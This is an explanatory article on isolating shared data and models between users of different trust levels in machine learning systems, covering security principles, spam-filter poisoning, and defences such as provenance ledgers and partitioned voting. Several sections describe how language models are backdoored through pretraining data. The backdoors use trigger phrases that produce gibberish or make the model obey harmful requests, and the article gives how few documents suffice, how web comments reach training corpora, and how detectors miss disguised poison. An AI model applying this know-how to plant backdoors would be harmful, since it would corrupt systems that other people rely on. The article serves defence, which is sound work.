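# Isolating shared data and components between users with different trust levels in machine learning systems

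## What users of a machine learning system share, and what a trust level is

A machine learning system is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most such systems serve many people at once, who share the program, the examples it learned from, the numbers it learned, the documents it looks up and the computer it runs on. The operator rarely trusts all these users equally. A hospital trusts its physicians' notes more than text from a public website, and a firm that rents out a language model may have two customers who compete with each other.

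Sharing can lead to contamination and leaks. Contamination occurs when one user's data or requests change what another user receives. It is usually called poisoning when someone does it on purpose, by planting bad training data or bad stored documents. A leak occurs when information about one user's data reaches somebody not entitled to it. Isolation techniques keep these effects from crossing between users. The most extreme form of isolation gives every user a separate system, which prevents nearly all contamination and leaks but also loses most of the benefits of sharing.

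### Least common mechanism

The problem is older than machine learning. By the 1970s, many people could work on one time-sharing computer, and an intruder could well be one of its legitimate users. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave eight principles for designing protection into computers. One of them, least common mechanism, was to minimize the machinery that several users share and all depend on.

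They gave two reasons. Every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between users, especially if it contains variables that the users share. A mechanism that serves all users must also satisfy all of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying a few. In their example, the designer of an operating system could build a new function into the supervisor, the privileged core that all users depend on, or supply it as a library routine that each user runs as if it were their own. They recommended the library routine because a user who distrusts it can replace it or not use it, and so avoid any mistakes in it.

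Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and sharing is sometimes worth the risk. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) give training on private data as an example in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*. Each person could add random noise to their own data before handing it over, and would then not need to trust a shared mechanism. But the noise this requires can spoil the data for learning, so a shared mechanism that protects everyone's data together becomes attractive.

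*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applied the principle to machine learning more broadly, with four examples. An operator could run resource-intensive checks for poisoning on data from the internet or outside labellers, and skip them for data that a trusted party collected and labelled. The operator could also give contributors different privacy guarantees, because in a medical application, for example, some patients may have agreed to let researchers use their records and others may not have. The operator could keep two variants of one system, one of which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it, and choose between them according to how confidential the data are. A model that resists manipulated inputs but takes a lot of resources to run could answer queries from strangers, while trusted users get a less robust model that takes fewer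 resources or is simply more accurate.

In these examples, Papernot splits the mechanism by trust level rather than giving each user a private system. This is a looser reading of the principle, and probably the only practical one. He offers the examples as possibilities, without measurements. All of them depend on sorting users and sources correctly, because an attacker who gets onto the trusted list can submit data that skip the checks.

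### Two kinds of trust

"Trusted" has two meanings in those examples. The poisoning checks and the robust model deal with people who might supply bad data, while the privacy guarantees and the encryption deal with people who might see too much. Computer security calls the first concern integrity and the second confidentiality. The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines integrity as the property that an object changes only in a specified and authorised manner, and confidentiality as disclosing data only to authorised subjects. A trust level therefore needs two entries, one for how far the operator trusts a user or source to supply data and one for how far it trusts them to see it. The two entries can differ because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, a saboteur need not be able to read what he changes.

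Two sets of rules from the 1970s cover secrecy and integrity. Bell and LaPadula proposed the secrecy rules in 1973 for the US Air Force. The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* summarizes them as "no read up" and "no write down", meaning that a program may not read data above its own level or write data to a level below. Without the ban on writing down, malicious code hidden in a program that a cleared official runs could copy secrets to a place where the code's author can read them. The Biba rules for integrity reverse these restrictions. Under the strict policy in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), also written for the Air Force, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or change data more trustworthy than itself.

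| Rules | A program may read | A program may write |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (confidentiality) | at its own level and below | at its own level and above |
| Biba (integrity) | at its own level and above | at its own level and below |

One label cannot control both who can read data and who can change it. MITRE gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people should be able to read it because it is useful for all sorts of harmless tasks, but very few should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A level high enough to stop saboteurs from changing the database would also lock out people who only need to read it.

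The same split exists in a hospital. A medical student on a ward may need to read a patient's chart but should not change the drug orders in it. The hospital relies on an outside laboratory to write test results into the chart but has no reason to show it the psychiatric notes.

The hospital can grade its users this way because its limits don't depend on their character. The student is honest but not yet qualified, and the laboratory is competent but has no need to know. The system also deals with accounts rather than people, so a thief who steals the laboratory's password can do whatever that account can do. MITRE doubted that anyone could grade people this way, because "human behavior cannot be so neatly divided" and someone who keeps secrets is unlikely to be a saboteur, which may be right as a remark about character.

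### One record and one request

Suppose the hospital runs a language model that answers questions from its staff. If the hospital wants the model to learn from a discharge summary that a physician wrote last year, it adds the summary to the training set, next to records from other wards and perhaps from other hospitals. The training set is the first shared part, and everyone who contributes to it has some influence on the model's answers.

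Training uses the set to adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The computer picks an example or a small batch of them, compares the model's output with the right answer, computes a loss that measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. It repeats this many times with further examples. A hospital would more likely start with a model that a company had already trained on general text and continue training it on the hospital's own records, which is called fine-tuning. In both cases, the discharge summary has influenced weights that every user of the assistant shares.

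Suppose a nurse asks about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. Before the model answers, the system searches a document store for relevant passages and copies them into the prompt, the text the model works from. This step is called retrieval. Anyone who can add a document to the store can affect the answer the nurse gets, and unless something checks her permissions, the prompt may contain passages she has no right to read. The system may also add notes from its memory, saved during earlier conversations, possibly with other people.

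The prompt then goes to a server, which keeps intermediate results from earlier prompts in a prompt cache. If the prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, as it will when every request opens with the same hospital instructions, the server can reuse those results. This saves computation, but an unusually quick reply suggests that somebody has sent the same text before. An unintended signal like this is called a side channel.

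Finally, users share the machine itself, which is often rented and also runs the work of other customers, or tenants. Papernot noted that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. A side channel on the processor could expose the data passing through, even if the hospital took care with the model.

### Why weights are harder to divide than files

The hospital can delete a document or attach a list of permitted readers to it. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that stored information comes in separate pieces like this, and that the designer builds a wall around each piece, with a door and a guard who checks each visitor. Weights aren't separable in this way, because one training record can change many weights and each weight reflects many records.

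Recording how far each record moved the weights and later subtracting that amount does not remove the record's influence, because the record also changed the starting point for the records after it. For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record it is trained on. The record 4 takes the weight to 2, and the record 8 then takes it to 5. Subtracting the first record's contribution of 2 gives 3, but a model trained only on the second record would have ended at 4.

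In symbols, each training step computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, xₜ),

where θ stands for all the weights, x for the current record, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The correction ∇L depends on θₜ, and θₜ depends on every record that came earlier. With one weight anyone can redo the sum. For a deep network Abadi and colleagues said that the sensitivity of the final weights to individual training data is generally hard to analyse, and the sure way to remove a record is to train again without it.

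A model's weights can leak training data too. Abadi and colleagues distinguished attackers who aim to extract training data from those who only want to test whether a given record was in the training set. Even the test can expose sensitive information. If the training set comes from a cancer clinic, for example, membership can reveal that someone was a patient there. Some attackers can only query the model, while others can also inspect its weights, for instance because it runs on a device they control.

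Systems that follow Bell and LaPadula often raise a program's label as it reads, so that whatever it writes afterwards carries the labels of everything it has read. MITRE described a counterpart for integrity, the low-water mark, under which a program drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read and stays there until someone restarts it. If training is treated as a program that reads the whole training set, its weights are as secret as the most secret record and as unreliable as the worst source, and restarting it would mean retraining the model. Strictly, only staff cleared for every record could then use the hospital's assistant, and nobody could use it for work that requires better data than its worst source supplied.

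### Copies, labels and bounds

There are three broad ways out, and each has to pay in some mixture of accuracy, compute, delay, storage and upkeep.

The operator can make a separate copy for each trust level. *Multilevel Security* describes a version of this for databases, in which a low copy and a high copy run in separate virtual machines on one computer and a "pump" continually moves information from the low copy to the high one. Cheaper hardware has made the approach more popular. Keeping several versions of a model takes more storage, compute and maintenance. A model trained only on the records at its own level can also be less accurate, because it has fewer examples.

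Alternatively, all users can share one store, with a label on each item and a check at each access. The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor. According to MITRE, it must check every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy. Labels suit documents and memory notes because these come as separate items. The check adds some delay, but upkeep is the bigger concern. Someone has to assign the labels and update them when people change jobs, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an old check. In military systems, according to *Multilevel Security*, most applications had to be rewritten or at least modified, and without care, everything drifted into the highest compartment or the system broke up into thousands of tiny compartments that could not communicate.

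The remaining approach leaves the part shared and hides the data in it or limits what any one record can do. Encrypted computation hides the data from the machine that processes them. The best-known limit is differential privacy, which compares two training sets, d and d′, that differ in a single record. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S].

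With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent. With ε at 3, it can multiply that probability by up to about 20, which is a weak guarantee. One way to get the guarantee is to cap each record's correction during training and add random noise to it, but the noise tends to reduce accuracy. The bound also limits poisoning, though weakly. An attacker who plants k records can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^(kε), which is about 148 for fifty records at ε = 0.1.

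The bound also doesn't depend on who is asking. Abadi and colleagues observed that such techniques generally give everyone the same access, and that the ones they reviewed applied the same ε to every piece of training data, though weighting the records might change that. A physician entitled to a patient's record learns no more about it from the model than a stranger does, and must get the record from another source, such as a document store with labels.

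## Checking the less trusted training data: spam filters and web text

Papernot suggested reserving resource-intensive poisoning checks for data from less trusted sources, which helps only if the checks find the poison. Researchers had an early chance to measure this with email filters. A spam filter has to learn from messages from strangers because those are what it will sort, so its operator cannot limit the training set to trusted contributors.

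In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week, on everyone's incoming mail. An outsider who writes to one employee therefore supplies training data for the filter that sorts everybody's mail. The attacker could put anything in the body of a message but could not choose the headers, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack message as spam.

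### How correctly labelled spam does damage

SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If s of the S spam messages in the training set contain the word, and h of the H legitimate ones do, the score is

P = (s/S) / (s/S + h/H).

The filter gives each word a score from 0, for a word found only in legitimate mail, to 1, for a word found only in spam. It smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message. It labels the message legitimate if that score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

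The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a rare word occurs in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score, before smoothing, is 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the word, the score rises to 0.83. A word a hundred times as common, starting from the same score, would only reach 0.13. The attack therefore works mostly through less common words, and legitimate messages contain plenty of those.

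Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, based on mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages and added 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the total, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail, and most users would have been better off without it. Because the attack messages were so long, they made up a much larger share of the text than of the message count. At 2 per cent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set.

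An attacker can also try to block a single message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed only 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of targets. This attack is harder to notice than one that stops the filter from working, because the rest of the mail arrives as usual.

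Nelson and colleagues expected the attacks to work about as well on a personal filter. Separate filters would stop mail sent to one employee from affecting another employee's filter, but an outsider can easily email every employee.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each candidate message would affect the filter if added to the training set. The operator draws 20 messages from the existing pool of training mail, plus another 50 for validation, then trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate. The operator counts how many of the validation messages each filter gets wrong, repeats this with five random draws, and averages the difference. If the candidate makes the filter significantly worse, the operator leaves it out.

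The check caught every dictionary-style attack message in a small trial and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of about 25 in a validation set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two. The tiny training set probably helped, because one message has a large effect among 21 but would have almost none among 10,000.

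The check could not tell the targeted attack from ordinary spam because the attack affects how the filter treats an emailed bid that hasn't arrived yet, and the validation mail contains nothing like that bid. A validation set that included likely targets might fix this, but a cleaner one would not.

Nelson and colleagues drew the validation messages from the same pool as the rest of their data and did not vet them separately, which is reasonable while most of the pool is clean. An operator who can rank sources by trust could instead draw the validation set from the more trusted ones, but the check would then depend on that ranking.

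They also tried leaving the attack mail in and adjusting the filter's thresholds to suit the shifted scores. The filter then misclassified much less legitimate mail, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the mail.

Retraining SpamBayes on 21 messages takes little computation because it mostly involves counting words. For a large language model, the same test would require several training runs for every document, so its developers need other checks.

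### How many documents it takes

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, mostly from web pages by people the developer has never vetted. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models are trained on more text, so on that assumption they should be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained half of the models, spread over all four sizes, on about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter. They trained the other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half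 or double that amount. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

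The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in two other settings that Souly and colleagues tested. In one, they continued the pretraining of an existing model with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

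The experiments covered simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study did not test whether a backdoor introduced during pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.

### From a comment box to the training set

An attacker still has to get the 250 documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would reach one. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, for comment sections. In copies of the pages that had them, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training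 corpus.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | about 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set must try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting tools can manage. The filters removed most pages with or without poisoned comments. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2 per cent of the time, and pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5 per cent of the time. Graf and colleagues did not consider this difference significant.

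The true rate could be lower, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and tested only one set of filters. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but that text never reaches the corpus because the crawler saves a page before the advertisement loads.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish poison that Souly and colleagues had used in their main experiments, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Rewriting therefore protects less well against an attacker who wants to spread a belief than against one who wants to break the model.

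Graf and colleagues then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with planted claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, 0.1 per cent of tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary instruction tuning on clean examples shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, but the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after tuning.

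Clean post-training does not always help this much. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining data survived three further stages of clean training and affected the model's behavior when it acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. The trigger may explain the difference. Training on ordinary conversations can gradually change a general preference for Boeing, but those conversations rarely contain the trigger phrase, so they do little to remove the model's response to it.

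### Count or share

Graf and colleagues fixed the share of training data that was poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents. The two studies are still comparable because Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the size of the model.

| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Rise in preference before instruction tuning |
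|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

The first two rows have nearly the same number of tokens and nearly the same effect, although the share differs by a factor of ten. The next two rows show the same pattern at a higher dose. This suggests that the number of tokens matters more than the share here as well. The last two rows fit this pattern less well, and the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of the number from that of the share.

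The share matters for a different question, how much poison harms the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupt. Their results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

with an exponent a that was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. This was surprising because they could prove that, if the training loss depends smoothly on ε and training reaches its optimum, a should normally be 2. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

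To explain the fractional exponent, they solved a much simpler model, a regression on data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner caps their influence. A low cap limits the poison but loses useful information from rare examples, and a high cap does the reverse. With the best cap, the exponent is q/(q+2) if the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q if data are abundant compared with parameters, where q is larger when extreme examples are rarer. For q = 3, halving the poisoned share reduces the damage by about 34 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. It is still a hypothesis that these results carry over to language models.

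This is consistent with the 250-document result, because a model can have a working backdoor while its performance on ordinary text barely changes. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would prefer that.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a conflicting case, in which success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. They fine-tuned models on instruction data that carried a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, without visibly mentioning it. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both mixtures were 40 per cent poisoned, a far larger share than those in pretraining.

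One plausible explanation is that clean data can dilute poisoned data when both affect the same answers. Every clean example of ordinary conversation helps undo a poisoned general preference, but hardly any clean documents show what should follow a secret trigger. No one has tested this explanation across all these settings.

The distinction affects practical advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) and foreign partners, recommends adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples if there are few of them. It was published five months before the 250-document result. More clean data should help against a general loss of quality, but in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, over twenty times more clean data did not weaken the backdoor.

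### What detectors catch

Many detectors look for unusual text, commonly by flagging the examples with the highest perplexity under a small language model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this method on poisoned examples disguised as training data for improving benchmark scores. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent of clean examples, the detector caught 2.8 per cent of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, less than random flagging at the same rate would have caught. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text, so a filter that flags unusually predictable examples might have worked better, at least until attackers adapted to it.

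Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data itself. One flagged examples with unusual word frequencies, and another used a language model as a judge. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor with a strange trigger word. They flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of clean examples, respectively. Neither caught more than 6 per cent of the new poison, even when the researchers told the judge how the attack worked and what it promoted. The researchers concluded that developers should also keep records of where data come from and audit the trained model.

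*GradSentry* (2026) is closer to Reject On Negative Impact because it computes the correction each example would make to the weights. It then measures how evenly that correction spreads over different directions. Poisoned examples tended to produce more evenly spread corrections than clean ones, and removing the poisoned examples preserved the model's performance on clean tasks. This method avoids retraining for every example, but computing a separate correction for each one can take a lot of memory. The tests covered only fine-tuning, and pretraining sets are far larger.

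### False alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is this rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. The detector finds 225 of the poisoned documents and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 445 is correct. If a reviewer spends a minute on each flag, the review takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

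The developer could discard everything that the detector flags without reviewing it. This removes about 1 per cent of the clean data, which may be acceptable, and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to poison a model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expects this can plant ten times as many poisoned documents, which means commenting on about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000 at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. A detector that looks for odd text is also likely to remove a disproportionate share of dialect, poetry and writing on unusual subjects.

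Trust levels can reduce the work. Suppose that a tenth of the documents come from untrusted sources and that these include all the poisoned ones. If the developer checks only this tenth, the detector still finds 225 poisoned documents but raises only about 10,000 false alarms, which take about 170 hours to review. The developer could instead keep the original review time and use a more sensitive detector. This detector could wrongly flag 10 per cent of the clean documents in the untrusted million and raise about as many false alarms as the original check of all ten million.

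| Check | False alarms | Poisoned documents found |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 million documents | about 100,000 | 225 |
| The untrusted million, with all the poison in it | about 10,000 | 225 |
| The untrusted million, with the poisoned source wrongly labelled trusted | about 10,000 | 0 |

The last row shows how much harm a single wrong label can do. The source can be small, since 250 documents are less than 0.003 per cent of the nine million trusted ones. The developer would get no warning, because the check would still produce about 10,000 false alarms and reviewers would conclude that there had been no attack.

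### Small trusted sets

Another group of defences compares the training data with a small set of examples that someone has verified as clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) noted that some effective defences need a clean set less than 1 per cent of the size of the poisoned dataset. For a dataset of ten million documents, this could mean verifying 10,000 by hand, which is realistic.

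However, the trusted set has to be almost perfectly clean. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the earlier research showed five representative defences of this kind collapsing when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned, which is fewer than ten examples in a set of 1,000. A poisoned example does more harm in the trusted set than elsewhere because the defence uses it as an example of clean data and may let similar ones through.

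Finding a clean set automatically is also difficult. *SAGE* reports that the earlier work tried five ways of picking clean examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and that none was precise enough. Several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Such methods tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poisoned examples.

*SAGE* proposes a small verified set that contains both clean and poisoned examples, labelled as such. Experts already find poisoned examples when they inspect data or investigate an attack, but most earlier defences did not use them. With this approach, the trusted set does not have to be free of poison, but its labels must still be correct. A new kind of attack may also not resemble any example in the set.

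### Records of where data came from

A trust level is only useful if the operator knows which source each document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners recommend keeping a provenance database as a signed ledger, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision. The operator also stores a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that will almost certainly differ if the file changes. Before each training run, the operator should check the database's certificate, and stop and audit the data if the check fails.

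These records work well against some attacks on web data. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains may have expired. An attacker can buy these domains, often for around $1,000 and sometimes for as little as $60, and put new content there. If the list includes a hash of each original file, people downloading the files can discard any that have changed. This also discards files that their owners edited innocently, so the usable dataset shrinks as it ages.

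Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so a vandal who edits a page just before a snapshot can get the change into many training sets even if an editor reverts it minutes later. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking the pages in random order or freezing edits long enough to review them. Freezing edits makes the snapshot less current, and review only helps if the reviewers can recognise a malicious edit.

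Pages crawled from the open web have no original version to hash and no curator to review them. The guidance suggests accepting content only when it appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. This defence seems weak against the comment attack, which already uses many unrelated sites. If an organisation cannot vet web-crawled data properly, the agencies advise it not to use the data until there are better ways to establish trust.

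A signature or hash also can't show whether the text was harmless when the operator first stored it. A website's name doesn't establish who wrote the text either, because a reputable newspaper's article and an anonymous comment below it have the same web address. Current filters mostly judge the page as a whole. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier. Removing comments would be the simplest option, but it would also remove a good deal of ordinary human conversation from the training data.

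After an attack, a developer who finds one poisoned document can also use the ledger to look up what else came from the same source and which models trained on it. Poisoned documents, like poisoned notes in an agent's memory, are easy to delete, but removing their influence from a model's weights generally requires retraining. If the developer has split the data among several models that vote on each answer, only the models that used that source need retraining.

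## Splitting the training data and taking a vote: Deep Partition Aggregation

Splitting the training data among several models and having them vote can limit the harm from poisoned records, even if the operator never finds them. Each poisoned record reaches only one model, which the others can outvote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a guarantee for classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list.

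The operator picks a number of parts, k, and a hash function that turns each record into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines the record's part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The operator then trains one model on each part. To classify a new image, all k models vote, and the label with the most votes wins, with ties going to the label that comes first in the list of labels.

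The hash must depend only on the record itself. If the operator assigned records to the parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one near the start would push every later record into a different part and so change nearly all the models. Training on the same part must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sorted each part before training and fixed the random numbers that training uses.

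### How many votes an attacker can change

One inserted record goes into one part and affects one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. An attacker who inserts m records can therefore narrow the gap by at most 2m. If the leading label has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the rival cannot win as long as

m ≤ ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

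where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one, and the brackets mean rounding down. The operator works this out for every rival label and takes the smallest result.

For example, suppose 50 models classify a traffic sign, with 34 voting for "stop" and 16 for "yield". Nine poisoned records could switch nine votes and produce a tie at 25 each. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list, so the guarantee covers nine poisoned records if "stop" is listed before "yield", but only eight if it is listed after.

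The same reasoning applies to records an attacker deletes. An altered record counts as two, because the change can move it to a different part and affect two models.

This guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, so it covers the disguised examples that detectors miss. But it only ensures that the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison, and that answer may be wrong. Levine and Feizi therefore measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the result of the vote is both correct and provably safe against a given number of poisoned records.

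### More parts, weaker models

They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted records at which certified accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

| Dataset | Parts (k) | Records per model (calculated) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
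| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Each model is trained on only 1/k of the data, so it gets less accurate as k grows. On easy tasks, voting recovers much of the lost accuracy. A model trained on 20 images of digits is right only half the time, but a vote among 3,000 such models is right 93 per cent of the time.

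The guarantee can never cover more than k/2 poisoned records, so using more parts also raises its upper limit. Going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts increased the number of poisoned records tolerated on MNIST, but going from 50 to 250 reduced it on CIFAR-10, because weak models rarely agree by a wide margin. The best CIFAR-10 result covers only 9 of 50,000 records, or 0.018 per cent, compared with 0.85 per cent on MNIST.

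*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each part uses the most data-efficient learning method. Improvement would then have to come mostly from models that learn from fewer examples.

Splitting reduces accuracy much less if the operator trusts some of the data. Suppose a company took its own photographs but paid outsiders to label them. All the models can then share what they learn from the unlabelled photographs, and only the labels need splitting. Levine and Feizi found that, with CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, this raised accuracy from 70.2 to 90.9 per cent. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was still 89.0 per cent, and the predictions for half of the test images would stay the same even if 392 labels were changed. This version does not protect against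 altered photographs.

Training takes fairly little computation because each record goes to only one model. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes of processor time in total, and they can train in parallel. The bigger burden comes after training, because the operator has to store all 50 models and run every one for each answer.

### One part for each source

The guarantee holds up to a certain number of malicious records, but a contributor can often send as many records as they like. If each record is hashed separately, one contributor with a thousand records can reach all 50 models. The operator can instead hash the name of the source, so that all of a source's records go to one model. The guarantee then holds up to a certain number of malicious sources, which is eight or nine for the 34-to-16 vote.

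*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to federated learning, in which many devices or organisations, called clients, train on their own data and send only their weight changes to a central server. If the server simply averages these changes, a single malicious client can manipulate the shared model arbitrarily. *FLCert* assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, trains a separate model for each group and takes a vote among the models. It uses user IDs because clients cannot change them after registration.

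One test used MNIST images distributed among 1,000 simulated clients in 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 81 per cent when the images were evenly spread. It was at most 74 per cent when clients held different mixtures of digits, probably because the models agreed less often. Models could disagree even more if each group contained a single source with its own speciality. A model trained on data from a children's hospital and one trained on data from a geriatric clinic may disagree about a dose even if neither source is malicious, and every such disagreement narrows the margin of votes that protects the answer.

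An ordinary shared model was more accurate than the vote when there were no malicious clients. But the vote did not require more work from the clients, because a group's model needed fewer than 100 rounds of training, compared with about 1,000 for the shared model. The server had to store and query 500 models, though.

The groups can also overlap. The earlier *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trained each model on a random selection of clients. Cao and colleagues found that random selection did better than separate groups against large numbers of malicious clients but worse against small numbers. With only 15 or 20 groups, random selection estimated the vote too imprecisely to guarantee anything against even one malicious client.

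Both versions count accounts, but one powerful computer can pretend to be thousands of phones. Splitting web data by site has a similar weakness, because an attacker who posts comments on many unrelated sites will reach most of the parts.

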